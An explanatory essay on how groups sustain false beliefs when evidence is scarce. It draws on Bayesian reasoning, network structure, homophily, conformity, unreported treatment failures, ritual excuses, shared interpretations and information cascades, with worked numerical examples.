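# Why groups can sustain false beliefs when evidence is scarce, and the role of believers' social networks

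## The claim and the concepts it needs

A group of people can hold a false belief for years, even when its members are intelligent and want to get things right. Popular explanations usually blame individual believers' biased reasoning or lack of knowledge. Social epistemology, a branch of philosophy that emerged in the late 1980s, starts from the fact that people get most of their beliefs from other people. A newer offshoot, network epistemology, draws on economics, physics, sociology and several other disciplines. Zollman's 2025 survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes it as the study of how the structure of a social network affects which beliefs people take up, pass on and abandon.

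Much of this research bears on the claim that false beliefs last longest where disconfirming evidence is scarce and the people around a believer share the belief. Disconfirming evidence is evidence that should lower the believer's confidence.

Milton Friedman argued that the social sciences' lack of experimental evidence slows the weeding out of false theories but does not prevent it. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) examines that argument with a mathematical model of academic careers, in which senior scientists decide which junior ones get permanent posts. When the seniors judged without bias, the better theory always won eventually, though more slowly if the evidence was poor, as Friedman had argued. When the seniors slightly preferred candidates who shared their theory, the better theory still won if the evidence was good, but it could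 lose permanently if the evidence was poor and few scientists held it at the start.

The claim has a weak version, that scarce evidence delays the correction of false beliefs, and a strong version, that scarce evidence and like-minded company together can prevent it. Historical cases can illustrate the strong version but hardly prove it, since a false belief that has lasted a century may still be corrected.

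Neither version implies that a belief is more likely to be wrong because a group shares it. Most people who accept that the Earth goes round the Sun also learned it from others, and being among like-minded people can help someone keep a true belief despite misleading evidence, just as it helps people keep a false one despite good evidence.

### How a belief starts, spreads and lasts

In the late nineteenth century, many people in the northeastern United States believed that the "tomato worm," the harmless larva of the hawkmoth, could kill a person by spitting venom onto the skin. Newspapers carried stories about the worm, and people blamed some deaths on it. In *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread*, O'Connor and Weatherall describe the belief as one that apparently began in error and then sustained itself for years.

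How the belief started, how it spread and why it persisted are separate questions. It started with somebody's mistake and spread through newspapers and, presumably, talk. Neither fact explains why it persisted, because plenty of mistakes get into newspapers and disappear within a week. To explain that, we need to know why people who tended tomato plants every summer did not correct the story. A plausible guess is that anyone who thinks a caterpillar is deadly keeps away from it, and so never learns otherwise.

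People can also start a false belief on purpose. When evidence of the harms of smoking reached the American public in the early 1950s, the tobacco industry set out to keep people in doubt about it. The belief about the tomato worm began very differently, but to explain why either belief persisted, we need to know what believers heard afterwards, from whom, and how much of it could have changed their minds.

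O'Connor and Weatherall distinguish two ways that beliefs spread. In testimony, one person tells another, for example, that a caterpillar is poisonous, and the hearer accepts the conclusion on trust. In evidence sharing, one person gives another data, such as a graph of a virus spreading under different interventions, and the recipient draws a conclusion from it. Someone who received only the conclusion can't easily notice later that little evidence supported it.

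### Measuring the strength of evidence

To call evidence scarce or weak, we need a way to measure it. The usual measure comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability.

A person's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, from 0 to 1. Odds express the same thing as a ratio: the probability that the claim is true, divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.5 means even odds, and a credence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. A signal is one piece of evidence about the truth, right with some known probability. Its strength is its likelihood ratio:

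likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Bayes' theorem then takes a very short form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains the likelihood ratio as how much better a hypothesis predicts the data than its negation does. Evidence with a ratio above 1 raises credence in the hypothesis, disconfirming evidence has a ratio below 1 and lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. Disconfirming evidence can therefore be scarce because few items arrive, or because those that do have ratios close to 1.

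Suppose someone has no view on whether a remedy works and hears one patient's report a month. Each report points to the right answer 60% of the time, whether or not the remedy works. A favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so it multiplies the odds that the remedy works by 1.5. An unfavourable report divides the odds by 1.5 and so cancels a favourable one exactly. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is the number of reports on one side minus the number on the other. This is easier to see in logarithms, where pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying (Arbital, *Bayes' rule*).

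If the remedy works, this person needs an average of 40 reports, or more than three years, to become 95% sure of it. Being 95% sure requires odds of 19 to 1. A lead of seven gives only about 17 to 1, while a lead of eight gives about 26 to 1, a credence of 0.96. Each report moves the lead towards the truth by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so a lead of eight takes 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 reports. Some people would wait much longer. After ten reports, about one person in six would have seen more misleading reports than accurate ones and would lean towards the false conclusion.

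If each report is instead right 90% of the time, the ratio is 9 and a lead of two reports gives odds of 81 to 1. Reaching that lead takes 2.5 reports on average, which shortens the time needed from three years to a quarter of a year.

The gap widens for a person who starts out wrong. If reports are 60% accurate, someone who is 95% sure that the remedy is useless needs a lead of 15 to become 95% sure that it works. This takes 75 reports on average, or more than six years of them. At 90% accuracy, it takes about four reports. Similarly, in a model from *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, a study of how published experiments turn claims into accepted facts, initial belief usually made little difference to whether a false claim was accepted. It mattered strongly only when experiments were very error-prone and the community demanded little evidence before deciding.

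People do not do these calculations, and outside a laboratory they seldom know how reliable a signal is. The rule is still a useful benchmark for how quickly a careful person could correct an error. When signals are weak, even a careful person would correct it slowly.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Other people's opinions are signals too. Suppose ten friends all say that the remedy works, and each of them is right 60% of the time. If they judged independently, their likelihood ratios of 1.5 multiply to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which raises a person's credence from 0.5 to 0.98. If nine of them repeated the first, the ten opinions together have a ratio of 1.5, and the credence should rise only to 0.6. Double counting means treating opinions that rest on the same evidence as independent.

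The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave a short proof of the point, using the case of a guru with slavish followers. The likelihood ratio of two people's agreement is the first person's ratio multiplied by a second fraction:

(probability that the second agrees with the first, if the claim is true) ÷ (probability that the second agrees with the first, if the claim is false)

A blind follower agrees either way, so the fraction is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, if that rate is the same for the guru's true and false opinions. Agreement adds evidence only when the follower is less likely to agree with the guru's false opinions than with the true ones. For a friend who would repeat a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, the fraction is 1.125, which is some evidence, but less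 than an independent judge's 1.5.

*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that his examples are unconvincing. The algebra is sound where its condition holds, so the more serious question is whether real followers meet that condition. People who choose their guru with some discernment are less likely to repeat falsehoods, so their agreement carries some weight. Barnett, writing on how to combine outside opinions, argues that when an observer could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief carries only as much weight as one thinker's belief.

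People's judgments can also fail to be independent when they never speak to one another. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee this independence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, because voters who never influence each other may still have heard the same witness. If the witness misled one of them, the witness probably misled the rest, and adding more voters who heard the same testimony won't correct the error. Dietrich and List raise this problem for courtroom juries and many expert panels in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*.

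### Who hears from whom

In this field, a social network is a diagram of who hears from whom, with points for people and links for the channels between them. Four shapes are enough for most purposes, and the table describes each for a group of ten people.

| Shape | Who hears from whom | Links | Most steps between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Everyone hears from one central person, who hears from everyone | 9 | 2 |
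| Ring | Each person hears from two neighbours | 10 | 5 |
| Complete | Everyone hears from everyone | 45 | 1 |
| Clustered (here, two complete groups of five and one link between them) | People hear mostly from others who also hear from each other | 21 | 3 |

No network shape is best for every purpose. Zollman's example is the spread of news that is new to a community. If people believe the news the first time they hear it, clustering slows its spread, because people often tell it to others who already know. If people believe it only after hearing it from two others, clustering speeds its spread. In that case the news cannot spread through a star network, because only the person in the centre is connected to more than one other person. Networks that spread news quickly also spread false news quickly.

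Being connected does not by itself keep a group in error. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) studies people who pass on faulty readings of evidence, but it first sets out the standard benchmark without that fault. It finds that the group learns the truth, even if no single member can tell the truth from its rivals, provided that the members' combined evidence can, that everyone reads their own evidence correctly, and that each person's evidence can reach everyone else, directly or through intermediaries. Within this framework, a group can stay in error only if one of these conditions fails.

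Real networks are also far from random samples of the population. Homophily is the tendency to associate with, or favour, people who resemble oneself. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed evidence of homophily in marriage, friendship, work, advice and the passing on of information. It reports that race and ethnicity divide Americans' personal networks most strongly, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. Homophily in belief itself matters most for false beliefs.

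Even a moderate tendency for believers to befriend each other changes what a believer hears. In a town that divides evenly over some claim, a believer who picked ten friends at random would have about one chance in a thousand of finding that all ten agreed. If each friend instead has a 90% chance of sharing the belief, the chance that all ten agree rises to 35%. Their agreement would look impressive to the believer, who would have found the same agreement had the claim been false.

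### Two reasons for going along

In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational from normative influence, and researchers on conformity still use the distinction. Informational influence is agreeing with others because one takes their opinion as evidence, as when a traveller follows the crowd to find the baggage carousel. Normative influence is agreeing with others to gain acceptance or to avoid ridicule and other sanctions. The textbook *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* notes that informational influence normally produces private acceptance, a real and lasting change of opinion.

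An observer cannot easily tell informational influence from normative influence, since in both cases a person says what the others say. Deutsch and Gerard proposed using anonymity to distinguish them, since normative influence should weaken when people think nobody can identify which judgment is theirs. If fewer people agree when answers are anonymous, some of the public agreement was probably insincere.

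If a person would voice the group's view whether or not it was true, their statement gives a listener no evidence about it (its likelihood ratio is 1). If several members do this, each may mistake the others' statements for sincere opinions, and the view can look far better supported than any member privately judges it to be.

### What models can establish

In a model, researchers can change who is friends with whom among ten thousand people, or remove those people's confirmation bias, and see what happens to their beliefs. They cannot do either with real people. O'Connor and Weatherall also stress that the modeller decides what is true, so researchers can study how people come to miss the truth without waiting for political disputes over the facts to end.

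The central result is that a group's structure alone can produce error among careful reasoners. In an information cascade, for example, each person sensibly copies those who chose earlier and ignores their own signal, so the whole group may settle on the wrong answer even though its members' pooled signals pointed to the right one. A false belief can therefore be explained without assuming that the believers think badly. But such a model shows only that structure is sufficient for error, not how often it is the main cause outside the model, and O'Connor and Weatherall themselves consider reasoning biases very important in real false beliefs.

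Experiments can test both a model's assumptions about individuals, such as that people move towards the average of their friends' opinions, and its predictions about the whole group. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other, because a group may end up where a model predicts for reasons that are not in the model. Some predictions have failed. In averaging models, the complete network, where everyone hears from everyone, is among the most accurate, but Zollman cites an experiment by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson in which a small-world network, with tight clusters and a few long links, did better. Many of the large-scale predictions remain untested. An experimenter might be able to rearrange who hears from whom among five or ten people, but Zollman considers this impossible on the scale of online social media.

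## Why experience often fails to correct a false belief

In the earlier example of the remedy, a report arrived every month, and patients reported failures as readily as successes. Most people have worse evidence. Some beliefs concern events that rarely happen, and some outcomes look much the same whether the belief is true or false. People often keep quiet about a remedy that disappointed them. Even when everyone sees a failure, believers may have an explanation ready, and those who still have doubts may never tell anyone.

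### Rare, late and noisy outcomes

Suppose a farmer performs a rite every year to prevent floods, in a valley that floods once in fifty years on average. If the rite works, no flood ever comes. If it is useless, each year brings a 2% chance of one. A year without a flood is therefore weak evidence for the rite, with a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.98, or 1.02. Even if the rite is useless, the farmer has a 55% chance of seeing no flood in thirty years, which would raise his credence that the rite works from 0.5 to 0.65. Most farmers in this position would grow more confident in a useless rite without any error in reasoning.

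Delayed outcomes are hard to learn from because something else may have caused them in the meantime. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) review research on how groups improve their techniques by copying and modifying them. Improvement is slower when results are noisy or delayed, because people struggle to tell which techniques work.

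Illness provides outcomes more often, but they are noisy because many patients recover whatever they take. Suppose half of patients recover untreated, and an effective remedy would raise this to 60%. A recovery then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 in the remedy's favour, and a failure to recover has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If the remedy is useless, a healer who starts with a credence of 0.5 needs about 150 patients on average to become 95% sure that it is useless. The healer must also know how many patients would have recovered untreated, which someone who treats everybody cannot find out.

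The review *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* (2009) lists other effects that add to the false successes, including placebo effects and regression to the mean. People tend to seek help when their symptoms are at their worst, and such symptoms usually ease. The review also describes how healer and patient can convince each other. A healer who has seen many apparent successes expects another, and asks follow-up questions that invite the patient to confirm it. The answers make the healer more confident, and the healer's visible pleasure makes the patient more certain.

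People seem to make little allowance for other possible causes when a treatment is followed by improvement. In *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* (2024), a survey using scenarios about various conditions, respondents favoured continuing a treatment after some improvement, although the improvement might have had another cause. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014) gave people a fictitious medicine that did nothing. The more often people used it, the more likely they were to come to believe it worked. Frequent users rarely go without the treatment, so they see many recoveries after taking it and have few untreated cases for comparison.

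### Failures that go unreported

Suppose 100 patients try a useless remedy for an illness from which half of them would recover anyway. Everyone who recovers tells other people, but only one in five of the rest do. That makes 50 stories of success and 10 of failure, all of them accurate, so 83% of the stories are successes although only half of the patients recovered.

How far this misleads a listener depends on whether they allow for the patients who don't tell their stories. Suppose the listener is deciding whether the remedy is useless or raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%. If they treat the stories as a fair sample of patients, each success has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 and each failure 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Twelve typical stories, ten successes and two failures, would raise their credence that the remedy works from 0.5 to 0.91. All 60 stories would make them practically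 certain.

A listener who knew how seldom disappointed patients speak would reason differently. A remedy that worked would produce 70 stories of success and 6 of failure, so 92% of the stories would be successes, compared with 83% for a remedy that didn't work. A success story is then very weak evidence that the remedy works, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, while a failure story is stronger evidence against it, with a ratio of 0.47. The same twelve stories would lower this listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.38.

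De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, argue that even harmful treatments can keep a good reputation if patients who improve are more inclined to talk. To look for this bias, they compared the outcomes of weight-loss and fertility treatments in clinical trials with those that customers described in 1,901 Amazon reviews. They then had people choose a diet after reading different reviews.

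### How a remedy can spread because it fails

A useless remedy can spread even if nobody talks about results. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modelled a treatment that sick people take up after seeing someone else use it. Each user wins converts at a steady rate for as long as they display the treatment. In the simplest version, people fall ill only once and display the treatment only while ill, so a user stops on recovering, giving up or dying. This gives:

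average converts per user = converts per month ÷ (monthly rate of recovery + monthly rate of giving up + monthly rate of death)

A good treatment speeds recovery, so others have less time to see it in use than a useless treatment that patients keep using while they remain ill. But the model also assumes that people give up sooner on treatments that bring slower recovery. Which effect is larger depends on the model's parameter values.

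Suppose the illness lasts two months untreated and a sick user converts one person a month, as in the paper, and ignore deaths. If a good treatment cuts the illness to one month and nobody gives it up, each user converts one person on average. If users of a useless treatment give it up at a rate of 0.1 a month, they use it for 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 1.7 months on average and convert about 1.7 people each. The useless treatment gains more converts per user as long as patients would keep using it for more than two months on average if they weren't cured. When patients persisted long enough, the treatments that spread best in the model were ones that delayed recovery.

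The result holds only under certain conditions. Effective treatments usually do better if people go on displaying a treatment after they recover, because a quick cure then doesn't end the display. They also do better if the illness keeps returning, since a patient who recovers quickly then has more episodes in which to display the treatment. But treatments that also prevent relapses spread less readily, because their users have fewer occasions to display them. The result also depends on people being slow to give up on a treatment that isn't working. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that they will be slow where custom favours traditional remedies or where a remedy took effort to learn.

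The same model predicts few superstitions about how to find food. Hunger returns constantly and nobody recovers from it without eating, so people soon drop a technique that brings in no food. Tanaka and colleagues think this may explain why ineffective medicine is much more common than ineffective cooking or foraging.

Their most questionable assumption is that people copy a treatment in proportion to how often they see it, whatever happened to the person using it. In its defence, they list what an observer would need to know to do better: whether the other patient had the same illness, whether that patient would have recovered anyway, and whether that patient's judgment of the treatment is reliable. But they accept that conversation could sometimes cancel the effect, and that only effective treatments would spread if people strongly preferred what had worked for others. They illustrate the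 model with remedies such as a drink of rotting snakes for leprosy, but do not test it against records of how real remedies spread.

### Explaining failures away

When a village holds a ceremony to bring rain and the sky stays clear, everyone can see that it failed. In *When Rituals Fail*, Hong (2025) asks why rituals survive such failures, and defines a ritual as any practice that people use to produce a result it cannot produce. Rituals defined this way must fail often. A ritual to predict a baby's sex presumably fails half the time, and rainmaking probably fails more often.

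Believers can usually explain a belief's apparent failures without giving it up. The Azande of Central Africa used to ask an oracle yes-or-no questions by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. In 1937 the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard recorded how they explained its mistakes without doubting the oracle itself: someone had gathered the wrong variety of poison, the poison was old, someone had broken a taboo, or a witch or an angry ghost had interfered.

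Hong argues that such explanations can be reasonable, and uses a formula from the philosopher Strevens to show it. The formula covers the simplest case, in which a useless ritual always fails and a working one fails only when something spoils it. Put in terms of odds, it says:

new odds that the ritual works = old odds × probability that something would spoil a working ritual

Suppose a believer has a credence of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, that the rain ceremony works. One failure lowers that credence only to 0.945 if they expect something to spoil nine ceremonies in ten, but to 0.66 if they expect this in just one in ten. A believer who expects nine in ten to be spoiled would need about 22 failures in a row to fall to 0.66. In practice, rain also falls after some useless ceremonies, and each time it does, the believer regains some of the lost confidence.

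This defence applies only to believers who expected problems with the ceremonies beforehand. Someone who thinks ceremonies seldom go wrong, and finds an excuse only after each failure, is more confident than the formula justifies.

### Why private doubts do not add up

In Hong's formula, every failure still lowers the believer's confidence somewhat. Hong points to signs that people take failures seriously, though many anthropologists and historians have written as if failures left belief untouched. Communities have beaten and even executed rainmakers who failed, and in interviews some Christians describe how unanswered prayers led them to doubt. Failed prophecies have driven members out of religious movements.

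Hong argues that a belief can survive centuries of failures because nobody adds up the small doubt that each failure leaves. In the example above, ten failures over a lifetime would lower a believer's credence from 0.95 to 0.87. That person still attends the ceremonies, and their children, who see only a parent taking part, may well start again at 0.95. By contrast, someone who started at 0.95 and read a record of a hundred such failures would end with a credence below 0.001.

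Traditional societies mostly lacked such records. They passed on the results of rituals in stories, and people remember and retell successes more readily than failures, so each generation learned from a biased sample. People also judged their neighbours' beliefs by their actions. Many people take part in rituals out of habit or caution, since a ceremony often takes little effort and staying away may bring disapproval. Neighbours can mistake this participation for conviction, just as they can mistake insincere statements for real opinions, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

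Rituals often come with beliefs that discourage testing. Some religious traditions condemn disbelief as immoral, and some hold that gods or spirits hide from anyone who tries to check on them. Hong suggests that belief systems with flexible excuses may have outlasted those without them, which would make the surviving ones unusually hard to refute. Modern science has institutions that encourage testing. Researchers publish results and criticise one another's work, and in randomised trials they assign patients to treatment or comparison groups by chance so that they can estimate how many would have recovered without the treatment.

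Hong's paper argues from existing ethnography and theory, without new data. One of its predictions is that belief systems with more available excuses will last longer, which researchers could test by comparing societies.

### Solutions that feel right

In all the cases so far, something hid failures or made them less convincing. But Saral and colleagues gave people a score after every attempt and let them copy the best performers, and an inefficient solution still survived.

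The 480 participants fed nutrients to nine plants in a virtual field. Blue nutrients cost 2 units, yellow 6 and red 10, and each participant could use up to sixteen nutrients. The best solution was one blue nutrient for each plant, but random variation in the scores made this hard to see. Participants worked in chains of four generations, with three people in each generation. Everyone made six attempts and then wrote advice for the next generation. Members of that generation saw the final scores and advice of three predecessors and chose one to learn from.

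The plants were all grey for half of the chains and coloured for the other half. Participants could match the colours to the nutrients, for example by giving a purple plant both blue and red, but the colours had no effect on the score. The researchers chose the colours to imitate a common feature of magic and folk medicine, in which the cure resembles the disease or the body part it is supposed to treat.

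With grey plants, the average score started at about 660 and rose by about 17 points a generation, and the solutions cost less over time. With coloured plants, the estimated rise was under 3 points a generation, too small to distinguish from no change, and costs did not fall. The most common solution participants passed on in the coloured chains was to match the colours, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. It made up 38 of 240 final solutions, while no solution in the grey chains appeared more than seven times.

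Saral and colleagues had also expected people with coloured plants to pay less attention to scores when choosing whom to learn from, but these participants chose the highest scorer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for those with grey plants. However, they tested fewer distinct solutions (4.6 in six attempts, compared with 5.4), and the solutions they tested were more alike. Copying the best performer brings little improvement when everyone tries much the same thing.

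The experiment is strong evidence that appeal alone can hold a group back, because its two halves differed only in colour. It is weaker evidence of how long the effect lasts, because it covered only four generations. The difference between the two rates of improvement in score was only moderately clear statistically (p = 0.036), though the difference in costs was much clearer.

### Sharing interpretations of the same data

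People can also stay wrong when they all see plenty of data, because they tell one another how to interpret it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2022) model this in *Shared Models in Networks, Organizations, and Groups*. In their model, everyone has the same prior beliefs and sees the same news. Of the interpretations they have heard, each person adopts the one that makes the news most probable given those prior beliefs.

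In the main example, right-leaning voters think before an election that each side is equally likely to win, but that a left-leaning victory would probably be unfair. They give a fair victory for the left a probability of 12.5% and an unfair one 37.5%. They then learn that the left-leaning candidate won the count and that there is no official evidence of fraud. In this example, the election was fair.

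On the correct interpretation, this news would appear only after a fair victory for the left, which the voters had thought 12.5% likely. On a rival interpretation, the system is rigged so that no evidence of fraud would ever appear if the left won. The news would then appear after any victory for the left, fair or unfair, which the voters had thought 50% likely. The rigged-system interpretation therefore fits the news four times better, and everyone in a well-connected group ends up adopting it. Their suspicions don't change, because they now put the probability that the election was fair at 0.125 ÷ 0.5 = 25%, the same as they would have said beforehand about a victory for the left.

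More generally, when an interpretation fits the news well, the news is unsurprising and gives people little reason to change their minds. The more interpretations people exchange, the better the best one fits, and the closer their beliefs return to where they started. Wishful thinking plays no part in this. Many of the voters had the correct interpretation at first but gave it up after talking to the others.

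As evidence, Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe investors on a social media site. Those who were optimistic about a company became less so after disappointing earnings, and pessimists became less pessimistic after good earnings, but both soon returned to their earlier views. The model predicts this pattern, but people who lost interest in the news might behave the same way.

The model depends heavily on its rule for choosing between interpretations, which treats them all as equally plausible at the start. A careful reasoner would also consider how likely a rigged system was before seeing the evidence. If the voters had initially thought it less than a quarter as plausible as the correct interpretation, they would not have chosen it over the correct one, even though it fit the evidence four times as well.

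In the *Contagious Misinterpretations* model, people average their neighbours' interpretations with their own rather than choosing the one that fits best, so the most influential people determine what the whole group comes to expect. Opinions about what is true spread separately, and someone who has little influence over other people's opinions may have a great deal over how they read the evidence.

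In one of the paper's examples, 70% of people in each of two communities have received a vaccine. If it did nothing, about 70% of severe cases would be among the vaccinated. The actual figure is 40% in both communities, so the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. But the communities have different standards for what a working vaccine should achieve.

| | Moderate community | Demanding community |
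|---|---|---|
| Share of severe cases it expects among the vaccinated if the vaccine works | 30% | 5% |
| Share it expects if the vaccine does not work | 70% | 80% |
| Strength of one vaccinated case as evidence against the vaccine | 2.3 | 16 |
| Strength of one unvaccinated case as evidence for the vaccine | 2.3 | 4.75 |
| Verdict from ten typical cases (four vaccinated, six not) | 5.4 to 1 for | 5.7 to 1 against |

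The demanding community expects a working vaccine to be nearly perfect, so it treats each severe case in a vaccinated person as strong evidence that the vaccine doesn't work. The two communities reach opposite conclusions from the same ten cases.

Suppose the moderate community has 90% of the influence over opinions. If the communities share only their opinions, everyone eventually concludes that the vaccine works. If they also share their standards, and the demanding community has 90% of the influence over those, everyone concludes that the vaccine does not work, including the community that had been right. This happens even though no false data have circulated and neither community has seen the other's cases. If the two communities swap their positions of influence, sharing standards leads everyone to the correct conclusion, which they would not have reached by sharing opinions alone.

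In either case, the group becomes unanimous and increasingly confident. In another version of the example, sharing standards led the group to reject the vaccine, about ten times faster than it would have accepted it without sharing them. So a group's speed and unanimity don't show that it has read its evidence correctly.

The model's main weakness is that the people in it never compare their standards with what they observe. Someone who expected a perfect vaccine might lower that standard after seeing how rarely any vaccine meets it, and *Contagious Misinterpretations* accepts that this might correct some misreadings.

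### When people do correct errors

People are less credulous than some of these models assume. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier, Majima and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that people tend to reject claims that conflict with what they already believe. This protects them from many falsehoods, but it also makes them likely to reject corrections to errors that already feel right.

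Experiments by Mercier and colleagues in the United States and Japan show how a correction can fail to spread. Participants judged which of two squiggly lines was longer, on a pair chosen because most people misjudged it. After seeing that another person, or a majority, had been reliable on earlier pairs, most participants accepted the correct answer. They then had to persuade someone else. The best argument available was that a reliable source had given this answer, but only a minority used it. When the researchers gave new participants that argument in writing, fewer accepted the answer than among those who had seen the source's record themselves. So a true but surprising belief can be lost as it passes from person to person, even when the first person had good reason to accept it.

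False beliefs can also persist when they do great harm, even though people then have more to gain from correcting them. The treatment of failed rainmakers shows that high stakes do attract scrutiny, but people scrutinized the rainmaker and often did not question the belief in rainmaking. Planer and Sterelny (2024), in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, discuss a far more harmful belief, that other people cause illness, accidents and death by sorcery. The anthropologist Knauft estimated that about a third of adult deaths among the Gebusi of Papua New Guinea were violent, and that somewhat more than half of those, or more than one adult death in six, followed accusations of sorcery.

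Noisy evidence does not explain belief in sorcery well. People who blame a fatal snakebite on sorcery know that venom kills. They want to know why the snake was there just as this man walked past, and they cannot learn that by observing snakes. Planer and Sterelny agree that people check what they hear, but checking takes effort, and most of what children learn from their elders is true and useful. Open doubt may also be dangerous if others suspect the sceptic of being a sorcerer. These reasons may explain why the belief persists once everyone holds it. Planer and Sterelny regard the question of how such a harmful belief became established as largely unsolved, although they note that the specialists who diagnose sorcery and offer protection from it have much to gain.

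Whether people correct a false belief seems to depend more on the kind of feedback they get than on how much harm the error does. People correct mistakes about food and tools fairly reliably because they see the results, their own and other people's, soon and often. But Hong points out that traditional societies learned to remove the poison from toxic plants, which took many generations of noisy evidence, while useless and harmful medical practices lasted for centuries in similar conditions. Hong leaves open why these cases differ, but suggests that it depends partly on whether the method that works also seems as if it should work.

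## How copying earlier choices can lock in an error

People who cannot learn much from results can still watch what others choose. A neighbour who takes a remedy presumably has some reason to, and anyone with little evidence of their own would be unwise to ignore that. In 1992 Banerjee, and in a separate paper Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, showed that this habit can stop a whole group from learning. It can lead to an information cascade, in which each person copies earlier choices and ignores their own evidence.

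### How a cascade starts

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research that followed, illustrates a cascade with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. They decide in turn whether to take a remedy that is equally likely to work or to be useless. Each has heard one private report about it, which is right 60% of the time. Each can see what the people before them chose, but not what those people had heard or how they fared.

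Ann has only her own report, so she takes the remedy if the report is favourable and refuses it if not. Bob can therefore infer her report from her choice. Suppose she took the remedy. If Bob's report is also favourable, he takes it too. If his is unfavourable, the two reports cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Ann and Bob have both taken the remedy, and Carol's own report is unfavourable. Ann's choice has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Bob's choice is weaker evidence because he may have tossed a coin. Having seen Ann take the remedy, he would take it 80% of the time if it works and 70% if it is useless, a ratio of 1.14. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.71. Carol's report divides this by 1.5, leaving odds of 1.14 to 1 that the remedy works. Her credence that it works is therefore 0.53, so she takes it against her own evidence.

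The fourth person, Dan, learns nothing from Carol's choice, since she would have taken the remedy whatever she had heard. He therefore faces the same decision she did and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. Even after a thousand people have taken the remedy, their choices have a combined likelihood ratio of only 1.71, which justifies a credence of 0.63. Everyone after Bob adds as little evidence as the blind followers in Goldman's guru example, although nobody here is credulous.

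If Ann and Bob choose differently, their reports must have been opposite. Their choices cancel out, so Carol, like Ann, has only her own report to go on. A cascade still usually starts early. When reports are 60% accurate, one starts right after Bob's choice 76% of the time, and the chance that ten people choose without starting one is below one in a thousand.

The outcome can depend only on the order of the reports. If two favourable reports come before two unfavourable ones, everybody takes the remedy, but if the unfavourable ones come first, nobody does.

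### How often the group settles on the wrong answer

Let p be the probability that a report is right. Ann and Bob both choose wrongly if Ann's report misleads her, which has probability 1 − p, and Bob then either hears a misleading report too or hears an accurate one and loses the coin toss. Bob's part has probability (1 − p) + p/2, or (2 − p)/2. The chance that both choose wrongly is therefore (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. By the same reasoning, the chance that both choose rightly is p(1 + p)/2. In all other cases the next pair starts afresh with the same chances, so only the balance between these two numbers matters in the long run:

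chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

The table compares this with two alternatives. In one, each person ignores everyone else. In the other, 101 people reveal their reports and go with the majority.

| Accuracy of each report | Wrong when deciding alone | Wrong in a cascade | Wrong when 101 people pool their reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
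| 75% | 25% | 19% | almost never |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | almost never |

When reports are 60% accurate, watching everybody else's choices reduces a person's risk of error by only three percentage points. Sharing the reports themselves would almost eliminate that risk. Copying helps so little when evidence is weak because a cascade starts after a lead of two choices, about as soon as it would with strong evidence, and two weak reports are much more likely to be wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that copying never achieves more than half of the improvement that sharing reports would bring. It achieves about 8% of that improvement when reports are 60% accurate, and about 40% when they are 90% accurate.

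Everyone in this example reasons correctly. Carol makes the best choice for herself by following the others, but Dan then can't learn from her choice what she had heard. The group would therefore do better if people relied a little more on their own reports. If everyone in Bob's position trusted their own report instead of tossing a coin, 69% of cascades would be right instead of 63%.

A slightly better-informed leader can make a group less accurate. Suppose Ann's reports are right 61% of the time and everybody else's 60%. Bob has reason to follow Ann even when his own report differs from hers, and so does everyone after him. The whole group then relies on one report and is right 61% of the time, less often than if Ann had been no better informed than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel,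 voted in reverse order of seniority, so that the junior judges gave their opinions before hearing their elders'.

### What could save the group

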